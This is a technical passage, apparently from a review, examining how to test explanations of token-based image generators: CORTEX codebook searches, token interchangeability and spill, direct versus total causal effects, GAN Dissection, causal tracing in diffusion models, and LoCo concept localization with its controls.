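4. Adjust $P$ in the chosen region to lower the loss, and leave the other positions alone.

Suppose three codes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. Adding each random number to the log of its code's probability gives −0.59, 0.00 and −1.91, so the second code has the largest sum and is chosen this time. Its weight in the soft mixture is 0.59 at a temperature $\tau$ of 1, and 0.997 at a temperature of 0.1, where the mixture is almost the same as the actual choice.

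Throughout the search, the extractor receives only real codes, even though the gradient comes from mixtures of codes. When the search ends, the most probable code at each position in the region becomes part of the explanation.

### Turning one bird into another

To test the method, Yang and colleagues chose five pairs of bird classes that VQGAN generates well, such as goldfinch and water ouzel (a small bird that lives along fast streams). For each of 50 pictures per class, they searched for codes that would turn the bird into its partner species. The search could change only a fixed block of 4 by 4 tokens, a sixteenth of the grid. They left out the transformer extractor because its searches would have taken too long.

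Their baseline adjusts the 16 vectors without regard to the codebook and replaces each with the nearest code only at the end. The decoder turned both sets of results into pictures, and the four judges scored them. The table shows the average probabilities with the convolutional extractor.

| Judge | Original class: before | After baseline | After CORTEX | Target class: before | After baseline | After CORTEX |
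|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.795 | 0.571 | 0.505 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| ResNet50 | 0.780 | 0.563 | 0.498 | 0.011 | 0.133 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.766 | 0.573 | 0.529 | 0.003 | 0.098 | 0.131 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.758 | 0.562 | 0.519 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.115 |

(At least one text version of the paper gives the baseline's change in the target for ResNet50 as −0.122. Starting from 0.011, that would make the probability negative, so the table assumes that the minus sign is a slip.)

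CORTEX does better than the baseline on every judge, and the residual extractor gives similar results. Yang and colleagues describe the rise on ResNet18 as about 11 times for CORTEX and 7.9-fold for the baseline, but the first figure is the final probability divided by the initial one, while the second is the gain divided by the initial one. Dividing the baseline's final probability by its initial one gives 8.9.

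Both methods follow the gradient of the same extractor, so the comparison tests only how to search. Choosing among real codes throughout the search works better than rounding to them at the end, which makes sense because rounding can undo part of the search's progress. CORTEX could still beat this baseline if the extractor had learned the wrong features for "water ouzel".

The target class gains only about half of the probability that the original class loses (0.162 out of 0.290 on ResNet18, and 0.112 out of 0.239 on ViT-B/32). The rest goes to other classes, so the new codes probably also damage the picture or make the bird ambiguous. Damage alone is unlikely to explain the target's gain. If damage had spread ResNet18's 0.290 evenly over only 20 similar bird classes, each would have gained about 0.015, less than a tenth of what the target gained.

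On average, all four judges still score the original species higher than the target after the search, which isn't surprising, since 240 of the 256 tokens are unchanged. The averages don't show whether most pictures changed a little or a few changed completely. For example, an average of 0.131 could mean that 13 per cent of the pictures became convincing examples of the target and the rest didn't change at all.

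Two further controls would make the results easier to interpret. One would fill the same block with random codes that the generator does use, to measure how much any disturbance lowers the original class's probability. The other would copy a block from a generated picture of the target species, such as a water ouzel's head, into the same place. If the copied block raised the target's probability to 0.40, CORTEX's 0.178 would look modest. If the copied block raised it only to 0.10, CORTEX's replacement would be more typical of a water ouzel than the copied head, at least to the judges.

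### A species, or a pattern that raises scores

That last result might not count in CORTEX's favor. Searches that maximize a classifier's score are known to produce patterns that the classifier labels with high confidence but people can't recognize. CORTEX's search could have the same problem because nothing in its loss rewards realistic images.

The setup limits how strange the results can be, because the search can only use codebook entries, which the decoder learned to turn into natural-looking texture. Yang and colleagues show examples in which they restricted the search to a bird's head, and the beak's shape and colour gradually changed towards those of the target species. These examples suggest that the search can find real features of a species, but they are too few to show how often it does.

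The target's probability rose on all four judges. This is broader evidence because, as in the masking test, a quirk that affects only the extractor wouldn't change the judges' scores.

However, the four networks could agree because of the background, as with the water behind the duck. Water ouzels live along streams, so the search might raise all four scores by filling the block with ripples, even if the bird was still a goldfinch. Artificial patterns that raise one network's score can also raise the scores of other networks trained on similar photographs.

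Yang and colleagues don't report how high the extractor's own score went, which would show how much of the effect the judges confirmed. They confirmed most of it if the search raised the extractor's probability for the target to 0.20, but less than a fifth if it raised it to 0.99. People could also look at the edited pictures without knowing the target and choose between the two species. If they favoured the target, that would rule out meaningless patterns, and asking them what had changed would help to distinguish plumage from ripples.

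Even a recognizable water ouzel wouldn't show that the search had found a single set of codes for the concept, because the codes it finds have to fit the other 240 tokens in the starting picture. Searches from 50 goldfinch pictures could produce 50 different lists. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlap, though this would be easy to measure. If two searches each picked 16 different codes at random from the 973 that Esser and colleagues found in use, they would share 0.26 codes on average. An overlap of five or six would suggest that certain codes help depict water ouzels in many settings.

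The search could also pick codes that the generator never uses. The penalty on long vectors could make this more likely if those codes have short vectors.

### Codes that can stand in for one another

Listing codes for a concept makes sense only if it matters which code is used. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* provides evidence that close neighbours in VQGAN's codebook are almost interchangeable. The study replaced every code in a picture and measured closeness by rank, so a code at distance 12 is the twelfth-nearest to the original.

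At about that distance, the mean squared error against the source was 0.104, compared with 0.076 for the original codes, an increase of 37 per cent. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, was 19 per cent higher, at 66.4 compared with 55.8. The swaps made the reconstruction less accurate, but these increases were small for a change to every token in the picture.

CORTEX's extractor should also give similar vectors similar scores, so its ranking of positions may hardly change after such a swap, even though the names of the codes would change completely. An explanation might therefore be more accurate with "code 1187 or any of its close neighbours" in place of "code 1187".

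In *Understand Before You Generate*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) show an example in which two slightly different views of one image receive entirely different tokens. They point out that tokenizers are trained to compress and rebuild images, and this training doesn't require the same object to keep the same tokens.

Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, measured how much freedom there is in choosing codes. They worked mainly with LlamaGen, a row-by-row generator that, like VQGAN, uses a 16 by 16 grid and 16,384 codes. Its encoder normally gives each position the nearest code without considering the other positions. Kubaty and colleagues kept the encoder, codebook and decoder unchanged and searched for a token map that would reproduce the photograph more closely.

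The search starts with a mixture of the 16 nearest codes at each position. It decodes the mixtures, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the weights over 50 steps while a falling temperature pushes each mixture towards a single code. It then searches the whole codebook for codes that improve the map further.

On 504 photographs, the search changed 64 per cent of LlamaGen's tokens. It chose the second-nearest code at 17 per cent of positions and the ninth-nearest or farther at 10 per cent, so it didn't only swap near-duplicates. In a larger test on 50,000 photographs, the new tokens lowered the squared error by about a quarter on a typical picture and reduced it on 99.99 per cent of pictures. The encoder's tokens are therefore rarely the ones that let the decoder reconstruct a photograph most accurately.

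There isn't a single better description either. When Kubaty and colleagues ran the search twice from slightly different starting points, the two maps reproduced the photographs equally well but agreed at only 55 per cent of positions.

A simple model helps to explain why. If codes are scattered at random around the ideal vector for a position, in a space of $m$ dimensions, the probability that at least one other code has a squared error within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best is

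$$1 - (1+\varepsilon)^{-m/2}$$

LlamaGen's vectors effectively have seven dimensions, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives each position a 28 per cent probability of having an alternative code within 10 per cent of the best. About 73 of the 256 positions would then have one. The formula treats each position separately, but in practice changing one code affects which codes are best at other positions.

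Two token maps that reconstruct an image equally well by squared error can still decode to visibly different pictures. The search also smooths fine texture. On a sample of 500 photographs, the usual tokens kept 90 per cent of the finest detail, measured by the strength of the smallest variations in brightness, while those found by the search kept only 54 per cent. Since feather patterns help to tell bird species apart, one map may decode to a less recognizable goldfinch than another with the same squared error.

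All of these experiments used encoded photographs, whereas CORTEX explains sampled pictures. Several token maps may describe a photograph equally well, with nothing to determine which is right, but a sampled picture comes from one particular map that the predictor generated and the tester has on record. For CORTEX, the results therefore show only that the decoder can produce almost the same picture from quite different maps.

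The predictor may still choose among interchangeable codes more or less by chance. LlamaGen's smallest released predictor needs about 11 bits per token to encode the token maps of photographs, compared with 14 bits for guessing at random. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 2,000 codes. Part of that uncertainty is about what the picture should show, and the figure doesn't separate this from uncertainty about which of several similar codes to use. The VQGAN used for CORTEX's results may leave less room for chance, because the 973 codes in use are probably farther apart than LlamaGen's.

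One could test CORTEX directly by giving its extractor two maps of the same picture, each from a separate run of the search. If the top-ranked positions matched but the codes didn't, its explanations of single pictures would be more trustworthy than its lists of codes for a concept.

### How interchangeable codes distort a count

CORTEX builds those lists by counting, which works badly if several codes do the same job. The following invented figures are for 1,000 goldfinch pictures.

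| What the code depicts | Codes that depict it | Appearances per code | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green blur | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Black wing | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Yellow feathers | 6 | 500 | 3,000 |

A list of the two most common codes contains the ones for the green blur and the black wing. Yellow feathers appear more often than the other two combined, but they are missing from the list because the generator uses several codes for them.

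The result of a replacement test also depends on how similar the new code is to the original. Replacing a yellow code with another from the same group barely changes the picture, so the code appears not to matter, but replacing it with a code for brick wall changes the picture a lot. A tester should therefore report results at several distances from the original code, such as the nearest code, the twelfth-nearest and a random one, as well as the choice of fill discussed earlier.

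Splitting can also bias a comparison between two concepts, such as Yang and colleagues' counts of 10 "white doctor" codes and 10 "black doctor" codes. Suppose a model draws light skin with 5 codes and dark skin with 20, and uses the codes within each group equally often. A list of 10 codes can include all the codes for light skin but only half of those for dark skin. Even if both skin tones were equally common in the pictures, the count for light skin would be twice the count for dark skin.

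The published counts also depend on how many top tokens Yang and colleagues collected from each training picture to build each list. With the top 5, the counts were 4.80 and 2.35 per picture. With the top 10, they were 6.61 and 2.18, and with the top 20, they were the 8.55 and 2.32 given earlier. The ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.7, and the paper's headline figure is the highest of the three. All three settings show a bias in the same direction, but we can't determine from them how strong it is.

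If a tester groups similar codes before counting, the result depends on how the groups are made. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* divides a codebook into groups of equal size to train a predictor. Groups of equal size could split a large family of yellows or merge a small one with other codes, so a tester should try several group sizes.

### Pixels outside the patch

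Patch masks and red boxes assume that a token affects mainly its own patch. The results of Kubaty and colleagues' search show how well this assumption holds for LlamaGen's decoder. Patches whose token stayed the same accounted for 32 per cent of the total reduction in squared error. Since 36 per cent of the tokens stayed the same, an average unchanged patch improved about 84 per cent as much as an average changed one. The improvement in unchanged patches must have come from changes to tokens elsewhere in the grid.

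This doesn't show how far a token's influence reaches. With 64 per cent of tokens changed, nearly every unchanged patch had changed neighbours, so the whole effect could have come from next door. It would be clearer to change one token at a time. Let $\Delta_u$ be the change in pixel $u$ after replacing the token at position $i$ and decoding again. The share of the change that falls outside the token's own patch is

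$$\text{spill}_i = \frac{\sum_{u \notin \text{patch}_i} \Delta_u^2}{\sum_{u} \Delta_u^2}$$

A value of zero would justify patch masks completely. Measuring how the change declines with distance would show whether slightly larger masks were enough.

Mixing also means that the effects of two tokens don't simply add up. Kubaty and colleagues approximate the reconstruction error near a given map by a quadratic function. In that approximation, if changing token $i$ by a vector $e_i$ alters the error by $F_i$, and changing token $j$ by $e_j$ alters it by $F_j$, then changing both alters it by

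$$F_i + F_j + e_i^{\top} \mathbf{H}_{ij}\, e_j$$

The matrix $\mathbf{H}_{ij}$ describes how strongly the decoder links positions $i$ and $j$. If it is zero, a tester can measure the effect of changing each token separately and add the results. Otherwise the two changes can cancel or reinforce each other, which a ranking of single tokens doesn't show.

For eight LlamaGen pictures, Kubaty and colleagues estimated how much an assignment rule could gain from using these links. The best rule that treats positions separately had 1.96 times the error of one that chooses each code in light of earlier choices. When they estimated the matrix a second way, over distances as large as those between codes, the ratio was only 1.18. They consider the approximation reliable only as a qualitative guide, so it supports the claim that the links matter but not a precise figure for how much.

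Spill affects CORTEX's bird test too. Yang and colleagues describe their edits as preserving other regions, and the tokens outside the block do stay the same, but the pixels may not. A tester could check this by cutting the edited block out of the new picture, pasting it into the original, and asking the judges again. If the target's probability dropped back, part of the effect had come from pixels outside the block. (The pasted edges might lower the score a little as well, so pasting a redecoded but unedited block would be a useful comparison.)

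### Tokens that have no patch

TiTok's tokens have no patches to cover because they don't form a grid. Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024) designed TiTok to describe a 256 by 256 pixel image with as few as 32 tokens instead of a grid of 256 (*An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*).

TiTok's encoder is a transformer that receives the picture's patches together with 32 extra vectors. Attention lets each extra vector collect information from the whole picture. The encoder outputs only these 32 vectors, and a quantizer replaces each with the nearest code. The decoder, also a transformer, receives the 32 codes along with a grid of identical placeholders, one for each patch to be drawn. The placeholders contain no information about the picture, so every patch has to get its content from the 32 codes, and any code can contribute to any patch.

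A tester therefore can't mask token 7 in TiTok by covering one patch of the image. Covering the top-left corner, for example, would hide only part of what many tokens contributed. CORTEX's codebook search could still run on TiTok with a suitable extractor, but the user couldn't restrict it to a bird's head by choosing a block of tokens.

Replacement also works when tokens aren't arranged in a grid, since one can still change token 7, decode again, and map where the picture changes. With a codebook of 1,024 entries, which Yu and colleagues used in their first experiments, a list of 32 tokens allows only 32,736 single replacements, so a tester could try every one for a given picture. Averaging the changes for each token would show whether it mainly affects the bird, the background or the whole scene. Some tokens might have a fairly definite location, but the tester would have to find it for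 each picture instead of reading it off a grid.

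## Intervening in the process that chooses the tokens

Replacing a code and decoding again does not involve the predictor. To find out whether a token influenced how the rest of the picture was generated, a tester has to change the token while the predictor is still choosing codes, then let the predictor continue. Yang and colleagues report no such test for CORTEX, but researchers have intervened in other image generators since 2018. Their results show what such a test can establish and how it can mislead.

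### Keeping the later tokens or choosing them again

Take a finished token map $s$ from a row-by-row generator with label or prompt $c$, and let $Y$ be a judge's score for "goldfinch" after decoding. A tester replaces the token $s_i$ with another code $k$. The direct effect keeps every other token as it was:

$$\text{direct}_i(k) = Y(s_{<i}, s_i, s_{>i}) - Y(s_{<i}, k, s_{>i})$$

The total effect lets the predictor choose all the later tokens again:

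$$\text{total}_i(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(s_{<i}, s_i, S_{>i})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(s_{<i}, k, S'_{>i})\big]$$

Here $S_{>i}$ is a fresh draw from $p(\cdot \mid s_{<i}, s_i, c)$ and $S'_{>i}$ is a fresh draw from $p(\cdot \mid s_{<i}, k, c)$. The predictor has to redraw the later tokens for the original code too, because otherwise the tester would compare one picture, which may be unusually good, with an average over many.

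The two effects can differ greatly. Suppose a generator makes pictures from three tokens, and the prompt is "a small bird". Token 1 is background, either leaves or ripples. Tokens 2 and 3 are plumage, either yellow or grey. The predictor makes token 2 yellow with probability 0.9 after leaves and 0.1 after ripples. It then gives token 3 the same colour as token 2 with probability 0.9. The judge's probability for "goldfinch" starts at 0.05, and rises by 0.05 for leaves and by 0.40 for each yellow token.

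A picture with leaves and two yellow tokens scores 0.90. Changing the leaves to ripples while keeping the plumage lowers the score to 0.85, so the direct effect is 0.05. If the predictor redraws the plumage after leaves, token 2 is yellow 90 per cent of the time and token 3 82 per cent, and the average score is 0.788. After ripples, those figures are 10 and 18 per cent, and the average score is 0.162. The total effect is therefore 0.626, more than twelve times the direct effect.

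| Token changed | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, leaves to ripples | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 2, yellow to grey | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 3, yellow to grey | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A masking test would rank the background last, but its total effect is larger than token 3's, even though it depicts no part of the bird. The last token has the same value in both columns because no tokens come after it. Both columns are valid, but supporting a claim about what shapes the result requires measuring the total effect. Yang and colleagues' edits to blocks of 4 by 4 tokens measure only the direct effect.

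The definitions also work for other generators if "later" refers to the order in which the generator fills the grid. In MaskGIT, the later tokens are those that the predictor keeps in subsequent passes. In VAR, they are the tokens at finer scales, and tokens at the same scale can't affect one another's selection.

### How many redraws an average needs

Measuring the direct effect takes one extra run of the decoder and involves no randomness. The total effect is a difference between two averages, so a single pair of pictures gives a poor estimate of it. In the three-token example, an estimate from one pair could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.85.

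If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both versions and the tester draws $n$ pictures for each, with a different random seed for each picture, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\text{estimate} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.247 for both versions, so an interval of ±0.10 requires 47 seeds per version. That is more than narrow enough for an effect of 0.63. An effect of 0.05 needs an interval of perhaps ±0.025, which requires about 750 seeds per version. Testing all 256 positions of a VQGAN picture at that precision would mean generating 384,000 partly redrawn pictures, so a tester would have to settle for the top-ranked tokens and some controls. Using the same random numbers for both versions reduces the number of seeds needed, because the two scores then tend to vary together. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, half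 as many seeds are enough.

More seeds for one picture only pin down the effect in that picture. A claim about goldfinches in general also has to allow for differences between pictures. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effect across pictures. With $m$ pictures and $n$ seeds per version for each, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

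Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and the tester can run 1,000 pairs. Ten pairs for each of 100 pictures give an interval of ±0.045, while one pair for each of 1,000 pictures gives ±0.025. Spreading the seeds over as many pictures as possible therefore gives a more precise average over a concept.

### Necessary, sufficient and specific

The claim "this part causes the goldfinch" can mean several things, each with a different test. Let $A$ be a set of tokens, or of places inside the predictor. The tester needs ordinary runs with the label "goldfinch" and neutral runs with a label such as "bird".

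| Property | Intervention | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Give $A$ its neutral values in a goldfinch run | The goldfinch score falls |
| Sufficiency | Give $A$ its goldfinch values in a neutral run | The goldfinch score rises |
| Specificity | Repeat the necessity test, measure other content, and change equally many places outside $A$ | Other content stays the same, and changes elsewhere do less to the goldfinch |

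All three are matters of degree. Suppose goldfinch runs score 0.80 on average and neutral runs 0.02. If neutralizing $A$ lowers the score to 0.30 and adding $A$ to a neutral run raises it to 0.12, then $A$ is largely necessary but far from sufficient. If neutralizing the same number of random places lowers the score to 0.35, then neutralizing $A$ has little more effect than neutralizing random places, and the test mostly shows that the generator is easy to disrupt.

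Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a different test that is also called "sufficiency". It removes the components an explanation calls unimportant and checks that performance is preserved. This is close to keeping only $A$, but it starts from a working run rather than a neutral one, so whatever else remains in place can still help.

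### Switching units off and on in a GAN

The first systematic interventions in an image generator predate today's token-based systems. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, without tokens. They looked for units, meaning channels of a layer, that were active wherever the picture showed a particular object. They located the objects with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. In a generator of dining rooms, the area where one unit was active overlapped well with tables of many colours and shapes.

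Such a match is only a correlation, as Bau and colleagues pointed out, so they forced sets of units off (to zero) and on (to their average value where the object is present) and ran the remaining layers again. Let $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ be the resulting pictures and $s_c$ the segmentation network's map of object $c$. Their measure, the average causal effect, is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

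This measure combines a sufficiency test and a necessity test in a single number, so a set of units that adds trees when forced on could score well even if forcing it off changes nothing. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by also reporting the effect of switching units off by itself.

To choose the units, Bau and colleagues gave each one a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to maximize $\delta$, and kept the top 20 of the layer's 512 units. In 1,000 pictures of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units chosen for people removed most of the people, and the same was true of curtains and windows. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference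 room and windows as essential to a bedroom. Twenty units may also have been too few. In one layer of their living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so switching off 20 there would leave 45.

Forcing units on gave the most informative result. Bau and colleagues activated the same 20 "door" units at single locations in pictures of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and matched each building's style and angle. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The added signal was identical everywhere, so later layers must have amplified it in some places and suppressed it in others. A total effect includes these later changes, which a test that freezes everything else would miss.

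By looking at pictures, they also found 20 units that seemed to cause visual flaws, and switched them off. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated pictures with real photographs and is lower when the two are more alike, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. They also ran a random control, which many later studies lack. Switching off 20 random units left the FID at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for pictures from the random control.

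### Causal tracing and where it stopped working

Later generators take a text prompt, and researchers began to ask where in the network the prompt's words take effect. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing, a technique from language model research, to Stable Diffusion. This diffusion model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network called a UNet, which turns noise into a picture over many steps.

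1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and record the activity of every layer.
2. Generate it again with random noise added to the vector for "Van Gogh", so that the style disappears.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but copy one layer's activity from the intact run at every step.
4. Measure how well the picture now matches the original prompt, using CLIP, a network that scores the fit between pictures and captions.

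In tracing, a layer counts as causal if restoring it alone brings the style back. This tests whether the layer is sufficient, so a layer can pass without being necessary.

Basu and colleagues found causal layers in many places in the UNet, and these differed between attributes. The UNet's first self-attention layer, for example, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, they found only one causal place for all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject. To test this finding, they edited the weights of that layer, which removed styles and objects. The same kind of edit failed in each of the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers.

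A year later, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models and found that the earlier result did not hold for all of them. SD-XL and DeepFloyd use different text encoders, and neither encoder had a single causal location. In SD-XL's UNet, only about 5 per cent of the layers were causal, and DeepFloyd's had no strong causal layer. DeepFloyd's UNet may still use the prompt, because tracing restores one layer at a time and finds nothing if a concept needs several layers together.

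Their replacement method, LocoGen, tests necessity. It gives a few adjacent layers a neutral prompt ("a painting") while the others still receive the full one, and looks for the smallest group of layers that makes the style vanish. In SD-XL, 3 of the 70 layers that read the prompt were enough for style and 5 for objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from several models, and confirmed the intended change in 92.58 per cent of cases. (The paper calls this a "direct effect", but later layers and denoising steps still respond to the swap, so it is closer to a total effect as defined above.)

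DeepFloyd again behaved differently. The layers that controlled a fact depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States". Rewriting the weights at these layers didn't work well. Basu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the editing method, which changes only how the layers process the subject's last word, although DeepFloyd's text encoder spreads the relevant information over other words too. If they are right, the edit failed even though it targeted the correct layers.

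### Finding a place and editing it

In language models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact need not be the best layers to edit. It also notes that a successful edit doesn't by itself show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the chosen component is necessary for the change, or that it is the best one to edit.

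*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens in a transformer layer. An earlier method had picked out heads that supposedly represent truthfulness, and adjusting them with a simple recipe steered the model's answers far more than adjusting random heads did. When the study searched for the best possible adjustment in each case, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones. The apparent advantage of the selected heads came from the recipe and the choice of measure.

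This weakens the editing evidence from Stable Diffusion. Basu and colleagues' 2023 comparison applied the same editing procedure to all 12 layers, which may suit the first layer better than the others. Ruling this out would require searching for the best edit at each of the other layers and showing that even those edits fail.

### Swapping the prompt in a coarse-to-fine generator

The closest precedent for a causal test of token explanations is the work of Jiang and colleagues on coarse-to-fine generators. The attention score suggested earlier as a baseline for CORTEX comes from their method, LoCo. For layer $\ell$, scale $t$ and position $p$, it is

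$$\text{score}(\ell, t, p) = \Big\lVert \Big[ \sum_{j \in \text{concept}} a^{(1)}_{p,j} v^{(1)}_j \,;\, \dots \,;\, \sum_{j \in \text{concept}} a^{(H)}_{p,j} v^{(H)}_j \Big] \Big\rVert_2$$

For each of the $H$ attention heads, at a given layer and scale, $a_{p,j}$ is the share of attention that position $p$ gives to word $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector that the word passes on. With a single head and a one-word concept, a position that gives the word 0.9 of its attention and receives a vector of length 0.5 scores 0.45, while one that gives it 0.6 and receives a vector of length 2 scores 1.2. Including the vectors matters because attention alone is a poor guide to causes. Kadem and Zheng cite experiments in which quite different attention patterns produced the same predictions, and others in which removing the most attended tokens often changed little.

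LoCo averages the scores over many prompts for the same concept and swaps in the neutral prompt at the 5 per cent of places with the highest averages. The generator then completes the picture at all later scales, so the measured change is a total effect.

Jiang and colleagues counted detections of nudity and violence in images generated from 4,703 prompts. They also generated images from everyday captions to see how the swap affected unrelated content.

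| Measure | Infinity-8B | With swap | HunyuanImage-3.0 | With swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections | 211 | 55 | 652 | 80 |
| Violence detections | 1,282 | 251 | 1,066 | 245 |
| FID on everyday captions, nudity swap | 29.32 | 52.42 | 26.35 | 48.32 |
| FID on everyday captions, violence swap | 29.32 | 46.24 | 26.35 | 44.58 |

The drops in detections are far too large to be chance, and they show that the chosen places are needed for much of this content. But the worse FID means the swap also damages pictures of ordinary scenes, so its effect is not very specific.

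A second version of the method fine-tunes the model at the chosen places instead of swapping the prompt. On Infinity-8B it leaves 75 nudity detections and an FID of 29.90, which is almost the same as the original model's FID. This apparent specificity, which the swap lacks, may not come from the choice of places, because the training explicitly penalizes changes to unrelated concepts and fine-tuning the full model gave similar figures (82 detections and an FID of 30.14). If detections were independent, the difference of 7 would have a standard error of about 12.5. Fine-tuning only the top places saves a great deal of time and memory, but these figures don't show that it removes the concept more precisely than fine-tuning the full model.

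### What the random and low-ranked controls show

An appendix to the LoCo paper compares the top 5 per cent of places with equally many low-ranked and random ones, on 500 prompts. CLIP measured how well the pictures still matched the target concept, which should fall, and the background, which shouldn't. These are the results for Infinity:

| Places changed | Match with target | Match with background |
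|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Changing the top-ranked places lowers the match with the target about three times as much as changing random ones (0.099 against 0.032), and doesn't affect the background. The low-ranked and random controls gave a similar pattern on HunyuanImage-3.0. These comparisons are better evidence than the drop in nudity detections because they show that the number of changed places doesn't explain the result.

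The low-ranked control is easy to beat because those positions receive almost no signal from the concept's words, so exchanging the words there could hardly make a difference. The random control is harder to beat, but its positions differ from the top-ranked ones in scale as well as rank. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7 per cent of the concept's signal is captured at the two coarsest scales. Those scales have very few positions, so positions picked at random from all scales lie almost entirely in the finer ones, where the layout of the picture is already settled. The comparison may therefore show only that intervening early works better. A fairer control would pick random positions from the same layers and scales as the top-ranked ones.

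The amount of damage random changes do to the background is also puzzling, because the neutral prompt differs from the original only in the concept's words and still describes the same snowy forest. The reason may be that the controls tested fine-tuning rather than the swap, since the paper also gives 0.185 as the result of localized fine-tuning. In that case, the swap has no random control. Jiang and colleagues report no error bars and don't say how many random selections they averaged over.

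The appendix also checks whether the top places stay the same from run to run. It measures overlap as the number of places two sets share divided by the number in either. The sets overlapped by 89.6 per cent on average over 100 seeds, and by 83.7 per cent over 20 prompts for the same concept. Sets for different concepts overlapped by 4.4 per cent. Two random sets, each containing 5 per cent of the places, would overlap by about 2.6 per cent, so different concepts use nearly unrelated places. A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, if a generator always put the bird in the middle, a method that always picked the middle would give very stable results.

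Finally, the paper compares LoCo with a search that tries changing every block (a combination of layer and scale) and keeps the one whose change removes the most of the concept. The best block lowered the match with the target by 0.102, compared with 0.099 for LoCo. For this purpose, a score that takes one run to compute did nearly as well as measuring effects directly. But the search couldn't choose individual positions, so a finer search might have beaten both.

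### Redundancy and compensation

All of these tests can miss a part that matters. One reason is that another part may supply the same information, as with the head and wing tokens that could each identify the goldfinch. Kadem and Zheng report that most of the 144 attention heads in BERT, a language model, contributed little to performance when researchers removed them one at a time. This doesn't show that the model could do without most of them at once.

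Compensation is similar, except that the replacement acts only after something has gone wrong. A predictor that works from a label can easily compensate. Suppose it draws a goldfinch's head in the usual place with a probability of 0.9 and, if that fails, draws one in a later row with a probability of 0.8. A head then appears in 98 per cent of pictures.

| What the tester blocks | Pictures with a head | Drop |
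|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | |
| The usual place | 80% | 18 points |
| The later row | 90% | 8 points |
| Both | 0% | 98 points |

The two separate drops add up to 26 points, about a quarter of the drop when the tester blocks both. Ranking tokens by single removals would therefore make the head tokens look unimportant. Testing pairs or groups reveals the problem, but 256 tokens form 32,640 pairs, so the tester has to choose likely ones, such as neighbouring tokens or tokens that show the same body part.

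In this situation, the total effect of a token can be smaller than its direct effect. If a tester puts a piece of brick wall where the head should be and keeps the other tokens, the bird has no head and the judge's score drops sharply. If the predictor redraws the later tokens, it may place a head elsewhere, and the score recovers. A large direct effect with a small total effect therefore suggests compensation, while a small direct effect with a large total effect suggests that the token influences the choice of later tokens, as the leaves did in the three-token example.

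As with fills, the value that replaces the removed part matters. Setting an attention head's output to zero may give later layers an input they never normally receive. Kadem and Zheng describe using the head's average output over a dataset instead, which reduces this risk. Bau and colleagues switched units off by setting them to zero, but their random control suggests that zeros alone did little harm, at least to the FID.

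### Why erasing a concept is weak evidence

Most ways of removing a goldfinch from a picture don't require knowing where the generator represents goldfinches. Changing random places in Infinity also weakened the target concept. In a language model, random attention heads worked as well for steering as the selected ones when the adjustments were good enough. A result gives an explanation little support if it would probably have occurred even if the explanation were wrong.

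Seeing a specific predicted change can be much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful erasure, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and erasing succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is right and 60 per cent of the time if it is wrong. A success then raises the probability that the explanation is right from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose the explanation predicts a particular change that occurs 60 per cent of the time if it is right and 5 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Seeing that change raises the probability from 50 to 92 per cent, although a correct explanation would fail this test more often than the erasure test.

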